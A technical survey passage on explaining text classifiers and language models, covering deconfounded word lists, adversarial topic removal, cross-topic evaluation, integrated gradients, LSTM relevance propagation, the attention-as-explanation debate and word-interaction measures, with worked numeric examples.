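Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, turn the problem into choosing a list of words that predicts an outcome beyond what the confounds already predict. Write $T$ for the text, $Y$ for the outcome, $C$ for the confounds and $L(T)$ for the words in the text that are on the list $L$. Their informativeness coefficient is

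$$I(L)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid L(T),C]\mid C\right)\right]$$

This is the variation in the best prediction of $Y$ that remains once the confounds are fixed. It equals the reduction in squared error from adding the list to a model that already has the confounds:

$$I(L)=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C])^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C,L(T)])^2\right]$$

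If the confounds alone leave a squared error of 4.0 and adding 150 words lowers it to 3.1, the coefficient is 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9. The published paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the coefficient negative. Only word lists of the same length can be compared, because otherwise the whole vocabulary would always score best.

The paper presents two algorithms for finding a good list. In Deep Residualization, a network first predicts the outcome from the confounds alone. A second network turns the text into a vector, and a third uses that vector and the first prediction to make the final prediction. The text contributes mainly by correcting errors in the first prediction. Unlike ordinary regression on residuals, this method lets the text and the confounds interact.

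The Adversarial Selector also turns the text into a vector and uses it to predict both the outcome and the confounds. During training, it reverses the gradient from the confound predictions before passing it back to the text network, so the network learns a vector that predicts the outcome well but not the confounds.

Each algorithm has two versions. The first processes the text with an LSTM and an attention layer that gives every word a weight. It ranks words by their average weight over the test texts. The second uses only word frequencies and ranks each word by the total size of the network weights attached to it.

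The team tried both algorithms on three collections:

| Texts | Number | Outcome | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 189,486 | Whether the response took less than 15 days | Financial product (18 categories), type of issue (131) |
| Stanford University course descriptions, 2010–16 | 141,753 | Logarithm of enrollment | Subject (227), level (26), requirements satisfied (7), final exam (3), start time, meeting days (26) |
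| Health products on the Japanese shopping site Rakuten | 59,487 | Logarithm of sales | Price, seller (207) |

They drew lists of 150 words from 500 random splits of each collection and compared them with lists from eight existing methods, including log-odds ratios and several kinds of regression. In each collection, at least one of the new methods best combined high predictive gain with low association with the confounds. But on the course descriptions, ordinary regression on residuals seemed to beat Deep Residualization, so the neural version isn't always worth the extra effort.

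These are the ten highest-ranked words from a new method and from an older one, with the Japanese translated:

| Texts | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Deep Residualization: full stop, ma'am, multiple, guide, submitted, 'nt, honor, comma, xx/xx/xxxx, ago | Regression: 100, fargo, wells, full stop, fdcpa, angry, owe, hipaa, file, across |
| Courses | Adversarial Selector: future, instructor, eating, or, doing, guest, sexual, culture, research, project | Regression: programming, required, prerequisites, computer, management, introduction, chemical, applications, you, clinical |
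| Health products | Adversarial Selector: polite suffix "masu", protein, polite prefix "o", grain, nutrition, polite prefix "go", formulation, dessert, tablet, soy | Regression on residuals: 75, 5, Nichiban (a company), 4, group, size, intake, sheet, chemical, mini |

The regression words for complaints include the names of a bank and two laws ("fdcpa" is a debt-collection act), which mostly indicate the financial product. Pryzant and colleagues interpret the words from their new methods as signs of persuasion. In their reading, "ma'am" and "honor" show respect, while "submitted" and "multiple" suggest that the writer has already tried to solve the problem. For the course descriptions, a log-odds test selected words such as "summer", "stability" and "attitude", which they found unrelated to the confounds or enrollment.

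Some of the new words still look topical. "Eating" and "sexual" probably indicate a course's topic more specifically than its subject category does. "Protein", "soy" and "tablet" describe kinds of product, and the Rakuten data had no product categories to control for. Full stops and commas may simply indicate longer complaints. The algorithms can remove only the confounds that the analyst has measured, and only at the level of detail measured.

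The paper also interprets the coefficient causally, under two strong assumptions. With the confounds held fixed, the choice of text must be unrelated to how the outcome would respond to each possible text, and switching between two given texts must always have the same effect. The coefficient for the *whole* text then equals the variation in the outcome that the text causes, but this doesn't show that each word on a short list is a cause.

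#### From outcomes to a model's scores

The analysis so far explains outcomes in the world, such as how fast an agency replied. To explain the urgency model, the analyst replaces $Y$ with the LSTM's score $f(x)$ on new emails and uses topic and any other measured confounds as $C$. The text fully determines this score, so a perfect predictor with the whole text would have no error, and the largest possible coefficient is the variance of the scores within topics. If that variance is 3.0 and a list of 150 words lowers the squared error by 1.2, the list accounts for 40 percent of the variance.

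The analyst should also report how much of the variance in the LSTM's scores lies between topics. If that share is large, much of what the LSTM responds to differs between billing and delivery emails, and the word list leaves out such differences by design. The list also comes from a separate network trained to predict the LSTM's scores, and that network's weights may not match anything inside the LSTM. The listed words therefore predict the score, but they still need to be tested to see whether the LSTM uses them.

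### Adversarial training and the topic information it leaves behind

Kumar and colleagues used an adversary for a different purpose, to build a classifier that relies less on topic. They had no topic labels, so they used the log-odds scores to estimate how strongly each text's vocabulary pointed to each of the languages. They then alternated between training the adversary and training the classifier. The adversary, a second network, learned to predict these topic estimates from the classifier's internal vector, while the classifier learned to keep predicting the language and to make the adversary's output uniform across the topics.

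Training the classifier against an adversary seemed to remove the topic information at each step, but the adversary could soon recover the topics again because the classifier still encoded them in a different form. The team therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and trained the classifier against one chosen at random each time, which left it fewer ways to encode the topics.

They tested the result on Reddit posts and on essays by speakers of eleven languages. The table gives accuracy in percent:

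| Classifier | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| One adversary, reversed signal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Many adversaries | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

The new classifier generalized better on the essays, but on Reddit it did worse than the ordinary LSTM, even on the unrelated forums. The paper's conclusion that it generalizes better therefore holds only for the essays. The reversed signal, which is also the basis of the Adversarial Selector, failed badly here. According to the paper, it can handle categorical confounds but not continuous ones like these topic estimates.

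The new classifier still retained some topic information. Masking the top 20 words per language lowered its accuracy on the Europe forums from 48.8 to 38.7 percent, about half the drop for the ordinary LSTM. A gradient-based word list for the classifier still included "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland". A list of its most attended words contained only function words and punctuation, which wrongly suggested that the country names had lost their influence.

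Adversarial training assumes that the adversary can detect topic in whatever form the classifier stores it. Even when this holds, the training produces a new classifier. Its word list can suggest which features of style are informative, but it doesn't explain the original LSTM, which wasn't trained to discard the country names.

### Generating descriptions within topics

The same adjustments work for features described in words, such as "the writer has asked before". Xu and colleagues add these adjustments to the Lasso step of HypotheSAEs, using groups that the researcher chooses, such as time periods.

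One version subtracts each group's average from both the features and the target, then gives texts in rare groups more weight so that large groups don't dominate. It assumes that a feature's association with the target has the same direction in every group. But suppose "please" goes with higher urgency scores in billing emails and lower ones in delivery emails. The two associations could cancel. For such cases, the other version fits

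$$\eta=Z\beta+C\delta+\sum_p (Z\odot C_p)\,\gamma_p$$

where $\eta$ is the prediction, $Z$ holds the feature activations and $C_p$ marks the texts in group $p$. The weights $\beta$ apply to all texts, $\delta$ adjusts for the groups themselves, and $\gamma_p$ measures how a feature's association changes in group $p$. A feature can qualify through either $\beta$ or $\gamma_p$. The price is a full extra set of features for every group, most of them zero when the group is rare.

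Xu and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of congressional bills, which they arranged so that they knew the true differences between two sets. In one test, they made the topics of interest progressively rarer in one set. In another, the differences reversed direction between two time periods. GPT-4.1 rated how closely each method's descriptions matched the true differences, from 0 to 1:

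| Method | Topics balanced | Topics rarer | Topics rarest | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Group averages removed, rare groups reweighted | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate weights for each group | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions written from the true contrasts | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Removing group averages is the better default. Separate weights helped only when the association reversed direction between topics, and otherwise did worse than no adjustment. An analyst can check for reversals by looking at the association in each topic before choosing a method.

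There is much less evidence from real data. Experts rated descriptions of congressional speeches and math lessons for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Descriptions that only the adjusted method found averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary method found. But each average covers just five descriptions, and two experts rated each collection. In the lessons, adjusting for classroom management replaced descriptions such as collecting items with ones such as prompting students to explain concepts to each other. In the speeches, procedural talk remained prominent even after adjustment for it.

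The method can't identify which groups matter or correct for a group the researcher left out, and Xu and colleagues don't present its output as causal.

### Testing models on unseen topics

All of these methods look for features that matter within a topic. Another approach is to test whether a model still works when the topic changes. A model that relies on topic words should lose accuracy on a new topic. The company could train a copy of its LSTM without any delivery emails and test it only on delivery emails, although this would evaluate the training method rather than the existing LSTM.

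*Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (Stab, Miller and Gurevych, 2018) tests how much models rely on topic when they detect whether a sentence gives an argument about a controversial issue. The dataset has 25,492 sentences on eight topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. A bidirectional LSTM had an average F1 score of 0.72 when trained and tested on the same topic. When trained on seven topics and tested on the eighth, it scored 0.59, despite having more training data. It found only 38 percent of the arguments, down from 81 percent, but a larger share of the sentences it marked as arguments were correct. This suggests that the model had learned some general signs of an argument and had relied on topic-specific ones for the rest.

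Accuracy can fall on unseen topics for reasons other than reliance on topic, so a control task is useful. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, trained small classifiers on BERT's sentence vectors, using sentences from one topic at a time. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which topic shouldn't affect. On unseen topics, accuracy (measured by AUC) was at most 0.03 lower for this task, but 0.09 to 0.11 lower for telling idioms from literal phrases, depending on the layer of BERT.

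That gap is evidence that topic matters for idioms, but topic may not be the only cause. The 2,566 sentences contained only 53 expressions, and each expression tended to cluster in a few topics. Testing a classifier on an unseen topic therefore also meant testing it on expressions that were less common in its training data. The best layer still had an AUC of 0.77 on unseen topics, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so much of the performance carried over.

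Testing a model on a different dataset changes more than the topic. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four transformers on 17 collections and found that the models performed markedly worse on collections they hadn't trained on. Feger et al. attribute this partly to shortcuts based on content words. But the collections also use different definitions of "argument" and inconsistent labels, so a model could perform worse on a new collection even if it didn't use topic words.

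A model that does well on an unseen topic may still rely on topical words. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained a BERT-based model on Stab and colleagues' sentences, this time to separate arguments for and against. It scored 0.64 on unseen topics, only slightly below the 0.67 of a model trained on all eight topics. They then used LIME, an attribution method, to list the 20 most influential words for each unseen topic, and 62.5 percent of these words were topical. The list for gun control included "guns", "criminals" and "background", but no general argument words such as "if" or "because".

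Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that some topic words carry over because the eight debates are closely related. To test this, they trained another model that could see only function words and the 67 nouns, verbs and adjectives common to all eight topics. It did much worse than the unrestricted model on the original topics, scoring 0.50, but beat it on two more distant collections, by 0.67 to 0.66 on one and by 0.57 to 0.50 on the other. They recommend testing on distant topics, or reporting the worst result over all pairs of topics. For example, a model trained to detect urgency in billing emails might do well on refund requests, which share much of their vocabulary, but fail on reports of a broken website.

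## Tracing a score back to words through gradients and relevance

The comparisons so far cover many emails at once and suggest candidate words such as "immediately" and "invoice". Attribution methods assign credit for a single email's score to the words in it. If an email scores 2.1, the analyst can see whether the credit goes to one of these candidates or to another word. The main methods can assign credit differently even for a single multiplication, so it matters how each one calculates it.

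### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a feature contributes its weight times its value. A neural network has no fixed weight for a word, but it does have gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to one entry of a word's vector is the rate at which the score changes when that entry changes slightly. Gradient times input treats this rate as the weight. For token $t$ with vector $x_t$, its share is

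$$R_t=\sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vector. One pass forward and one pass backward through the network give the shares of all the words. A positive share counts towards the class and a negative one against it. Some earlier work squared the gradients instead, which loses the sign.

Gradients are limited because they describe only the effect of very small changes. In the earlier example, an email has two deadlines, either of which is enough for a high score. Its score could be $f=\min(1,a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second deadlines are present and 0 if not. When both are present, slightly changing either one doesn't change the score. Both gradients are therefore zero, and both deadlines get zero credit, although removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

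### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address this by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real email $x$. The share of input entry $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

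A word's share is the sum of the shares of its vector's entries. In the example with two deadlines, $a$ and $b$ grow together from 0 to 1. The score rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each deadline has a gradient of 1 for half the path and gets a share of 0.5, even though deleting it alone would not change the score.

The shares always add up to the difference between the score of the email and the score of the baseline. To see why, write $g(\alpha)$ for the score at point $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

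$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0) = f(x)-f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the shares on the right. If a 100-word email scores 2.1 and the baseline scores 0.3, the shares of the email's words add up to 1.8.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total attribution within 5 percent of $f(x)-f(x')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Comparing the total with $f(x)-f(x')$ shows whether there are enough steps.

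For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline in which every word vector is all zeros. Neither this baseline nor the points on the path from it to the input correspond to real text. The paper justifies the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. Another baseline, such as a neutral email, would change the words' shares of the score because the email being explained would be compared with something different.

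They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets some reasonable requirements, such as giving equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. An analyst still has to decide whether those requirements suit the question.

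Applied to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the method credited sensible phrases, such as "total number" for numeric answers. It also credited the name "charles" for a yes/no prediction, which Sundararajan and colleagues call an undesirable correlation.

### Relevance propagation and the gates of an LSTM

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) compares this to working out how much of a person's income comes from each of two sources. If a unit's value is a weighted sum $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and the unit has relevance $R_j$, input $i$ receives

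$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number near zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −1 to a unit whose value is 4. If the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs get 2.5 and −0.5 (ignoring $\epsilon$). Apart from what $\epsilon$ and the constant terms $b_j$ absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the words' shares add up to the score.

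This rule handles sums, but an LSTM also multiplies gates by other values. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, introduced a rule for these products. If $z_j=z_g\cdot z_s$, where $z_g$ is the gate and $z_s$ is the signal it multiplies, then

$$R_g=0,\qquad R_s=R_j$$

The gate's value still matters because it determines how much relevance reaches the product. Suppose that, for one entry of the cell state, the forget gate is 0.9 and the old content is 2, so their product is 1.8. The input gate is 0.5 and the new candidate is 0.4, so their product is 0.2. If the cell state of 2.0 has a relevance of 1, the sum rule assigns 0.9 to the first product and 0.1 to the second. The product rule then passes the 0.9 to the old content and the 0.1 to the candidate, and nothing to either gate. The candidate's relevance continues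 back to the current word and the previous hidden state.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, later gave a mathematical justification for assigning all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They approximate the relevance by expanding it around the nearest point where it is zero. The signal is also zero there, so the gate's term vanishes. The result is exact only if the signal passes through a linear or ReLU function, and is approximate for a standard LSTM, which uses tanh. They also found that relevance shrinks as it passes back through each forget gate, just as a word's contribution to the cell state shrinks on the way forward.

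#### The sentiment experiment

In their 2017 experiment, Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with squared gradients on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The model's accuracy was 46.3 percent on the 2,210 test sentences, and 82.9 percent when neutral sentences were excluded and it only had to distinguish positive from negative.

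Relevance propagation and squared gradients each ranked every word in the test sentences by its relevance to the class "very positive". The top ten for relevance propagation included "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent", but also "screen" and "wall", which don't express praise. Its bottom ten included "forgettable", "overblown" and "nonsense". The top ten for squared gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", which matter to sentiment but hardly count as praise.

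The team then deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, by setting their vectors to zero. In sentences the model had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest relevance to the true class first, expecting accuracy to fall. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, expecting accuracy to rise. Relevance propagation had the largest effect in both cases. On the misclassified sentences, deleting words by squared gradient did worse than deleting them at random, because a low squared gradient marks a word that hardly matters rather than one that counts against the class.

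Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, repeated the test on the same model with more methods, deleting up to three words. They scaled the results so that 0 means no better than random deletion and 100 means as good as choosing words by how much the class probability drops when each one is blanked out.

| Method | Correct sentences, highest relevance deleted first | Misclassified sentences, lowest relevance deleted first |
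|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, gate and signal in proportion to their values | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance propagation, half to each | −3 | 3 |

The treatment of products makes a large difference here. Dividing the relevance equally between gate and signal produced a ranking about as useful as a random one. However, the test favours methods that resemble deletion, and it covers only one fairly inaccurate model. Integrated gradients isn't in the table because it had already done worse in two earlier comparisons on recurrent networks.

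Both experiments calculated relevance for the *true* class. The 2019 follow-up recommends using the predicted class to understand a single prediction, which is also the right choice for explaining an urgency score.

### Three answers for one product

The methods are easiest to compare on a function with only two inputs. Let $f=x_1x_2$, with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, so the output is 6.

For gradient times input, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, or 3, and multiplying it by $x_1=2$ gives 6. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 2, and multiplying it by $x_2=3$ also gives 6. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The share of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3$, and the share of $x_2$ is $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3$. For the LSTM rule, $x_1$ acts as the gate, although a real gate can't exceed 1. The gate gets 0,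 and the signal, $x_2$, gets 6.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | How much output would disappear if this input alone became zero |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | This input's part in the rise from 0 to 6 as both inputs grow together |
| LSTM rule | 0 | 6 | 6 | How much of the output this input carries as content, not counting control |

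All three calculations are correct. Gradient times input reflects that the output needs both factors, but its shares add up to twice the output. They match the effect of removal exactly only because the function is linear in each input. Integrated gradients divides the output without double counting, but the division depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the shares would be 2 and 3. The LSTM rule depends on which factor is called the gate, so swapping the names would swap the shares without changing the function. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to relevance propagation, which can give different shares for two networks that always produce the same output.

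A gate with a share of zero still affects the output, since closing it would reduce the output to zero. In "please ignore the deadline", the word "ignore" might work partly by closing the input gate when the network reads "deadline". The LSTM rule would then give "deadline" little relevance and give "ignore" none for having closed the gate. "Ignore" can still get relevance for the content it adds to the cell state. In the film reviews, for example, "not" had an average relevance of 2.5 to the negative class in phrases like "not good", while "good" had −1.4. Methods that score whole phrases handle such cases more directly.

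Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which of two methods counts as correct usually depends on which requirements one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The shares also don't reliably predict the effect of an edit. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 raises the output by 3, which happens to match the integrated gradients share with this baseline but wouldn't with the other.

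### The dispute over attention weights

Many LSTM classifiers have an attention layer, which appears to provide an explanation for free. Instead of using only the last hidden state, the model gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$ and averages the hidden states. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. With $w$ for the final layer's weights and $b$ for a constant, the score is

$$f(x)=w\cdot\sum_t\alpha_th_t+b=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(w\cdot h_t)+b$$

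Attention weights are an unreliable guide to the model's reasons, and the formula shows why. A position with a large weight contributes nothing if $w\cdot h_t$ is zero. The LSTM has also already mixed information from neighbouring words into $h_t$, so a weight on $h_t$ isn't a weight on the word at position $t$ alone. Researchers still often coloured each word by its weight and read the result as an explanation, because the weights look like percentages and come from the model itself. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in 2017 that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can affect the output of an LSTM.

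Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the practice of using attention weights as explanations on classification, question answering and sentence-pair tasks. They first compared the attention and gradient rankings of the words using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a bidirectional LSTM, tau was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both datasets, which supports the idea that much of the mismatch comes from the mixing of information across words in the LSTM's hidden states.

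They then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same, and often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction. This can happen because, in the formula, if $w\cdot h_t$ is close to 2 at every position, any set of weights gives a score close to $2+b$. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the positive predictions, probably because a few words are very strong indicators.

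Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, after cutting the weights off from the part of the network that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They ran four tests of their own:

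- **Equal weights.** They trained models whose attention weights were all the same. On two news tasks, these did almost as well as the originals, with F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them. Manipulating attention on such a task proves little, because the model hardly needs it.
- **Different random starts.** Retraining changed the weights a good deal in some cases, such as the negative diabetes notes, so alternative weights there were less surprising than they had seemed.
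- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. On film reviews it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.906. But its weights couldn't move as far from the originals, for a given change in the predictions, as the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed text by text.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simple model that reads each word without context. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversary's.

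The last result shows that attention tends to fall on words that are informative about the *label*. That is weaker than showing that the LSTM's prediction depends on those words, since a separate model used the weights. On one of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were also as good a guide as the originals.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different attention can accompany the same predictions, and they advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful account of what the model does. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a reader but may not match the computation. Plausibility isn't enough for finding what drives an urgency score. A more direct check is to change the attention inside a running model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Attention Degradation, Function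 Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) takes this approach with text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, redistributing 16 to 24 percent of the attention.

### Models that generate text

A classifier gives each email one score, so it is clear which score is being divided among the words. A language model makes a new prediction for every token of its answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attributions for such a model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the score, what is held fixed, the output to be explained, the generation process, and which tokens can receive credit.

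Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". There are at least three ways to ask where the answer came from:

| Question | Output explained | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped predict "noir" as the next word? | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt account for "noir", given the words already written? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
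| Which words of the prompt account for the translation? | The whole sentence | The whole sentence | The prompt |

In the first case, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. In the second, it goes mainly to "black". Nguyen calls mistaking the first answer for the second, and so concluding that the prompt hardly mattered, the "self-attribution fallacy".

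Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. By absolute value, 29 percent of the credit went to the model's own earlier words, 25 percent to the question, 10 percent to general instructions, and 36 percent to formatting tokens. Holding the model's own words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the previous one, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

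The choice of score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the raw score and on the probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.62. For the probability and its logarithm, the correlation was only 0.47. Log-probability always rises with probability, but the two have different gradients at each point on the path, and integrated gradients adds up those gradients. Attributions from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same score.

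In some current models, the shares also don't add up as they should. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, the selection can change suddenly, which makes the score jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the sum leaves them out. The typical gap between the sum and the change in score was 56 percent of that change at 20 steps, 121 percent at 50 and still 47 percent at 200. Keeping the selection fixed along the whole path reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17 percent. The ranking can be useful despite the gap. Removing tokens in ranked order affected the score more than removing them in random order for 91 percent of the predicted tokens.

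#### Influence through words the model has already written

Holding the model's own words fixed leaves out any influence the input had through those words. Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether an email is urgent, and the model writes "The customer has a deadline" and then "yes". The email may have affected the answer mainly through that first sentence, and an explanation that holds the sentence fixed would omit this influence.

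Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It applies any ordinary attribution method to every token or sentence the model writes, and records how much credit goes to each earlier part of the text. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the credit for each written part adds up to 1. With these numbers in a table $A$, one row for each part of the text, the total influence is

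$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate part, the third through two, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forwards through the text.

In the email example, suppose the model's first sentence gets 0.9 of its credit from "by tomorrow" and 0.1 from the rest of the email. The answer "yes" gets 0.6 of its credit from that sentence and 0.2 directly from each of the two parts of the email. The two parts have equal direct influence on the answer, but adding their influence through the first sentence gives "by tomorrow" a total of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 and the rest of the email 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

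The simplifications that make this calculation possible also limit what it can show. Because the method drops negative values, it gives no credit to a phrase such as "no rush", which might push the model away from "yes". It also assumes that influence multiplies along each route, as if the model were linear. And because it rescales the shares to add up to 1, they don't show whether the email mattered much. If a model answered "yes" to almost every email, the method could still divide the credit among the words. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified picture of how influence flows, not as a description of the model's internal computation. They report that allowing negative values or dropping the rescaling made the results much worse.

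They tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and the team measured the proportion of relevant sentences that got a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the best case, the proportion rose from 0.20 to 0.46. This measure assumes that the models use every sentence a person would need, and use them about equally, so it partly tests plausibility.

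Deletion tests reveal more about the models themselves. The team removed prompt sentences in order of credit and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE's order worked better in all 80 reported comparisons for arithmetic, multi-step questions and repeating facts from a list. The average improvement was 16 percent on arithmetic and 11 percent on the other two tasks.

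## Finding phrases and the effects of words in combination

Attribution methods divide a score among single words, which misleads when the words work together. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to a sentence with "not" and "good" either present or blanked out:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

Blanking "good" in "not good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so a method that credits each word with the effect of removing it gives "good" a share of −1. It gives "not" −3.5, and the two shares add up to −4.5, three times the real change. Averaging each word's effect over both orders of adding the words, as Shapley values do, gives 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". These shares add up to −1.5, but they don't show that "good" raises the score by 2 without "not" and lowers it by 1 with "not". *Towards Hierarchical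 Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with "not interesting".

### Measuring an interaction

If the two effects simply added up, "not good" would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. It scores −1.5, and the difference of −3 is the interaction. In general, write $f(T)$ for the score when only the words in the set $T$ are present. The interaction of words $i$ and $j$, given that the words in $T$ are also there, is

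$$I_{ij}(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

For a set $S$ of any size, the formula becomes

$$I_S(T)=\sum_{W\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|W|}\,f(T\cup W)$$

The interaction among three words is the model's score with all three present, minus the scores with each pair, plus the scores with each single word, minus the score with none of them.

The result depends on $T$, and a 100-word email has $2^{98}$ choices of $T$ for every pair. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) takes a weighted average over all of them. To reduce the computation, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words per text. This can miss words that matter only in combination. In a network trained on film reviews, the negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.78 of the total change in score. Another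 large interaction was between "crisp" and the "A" that opened the review. "A" had almost no effect on its own, and they think the pair reflects a bonus for praise at the start.

A negative interaction can mean that two words are redundant, as well as that one reverses the other. In the email with two deadlines, either one is enough for a score of 1, so the second adds nothing and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The analyst has to look at the four scores to tell redundancy from reversal.

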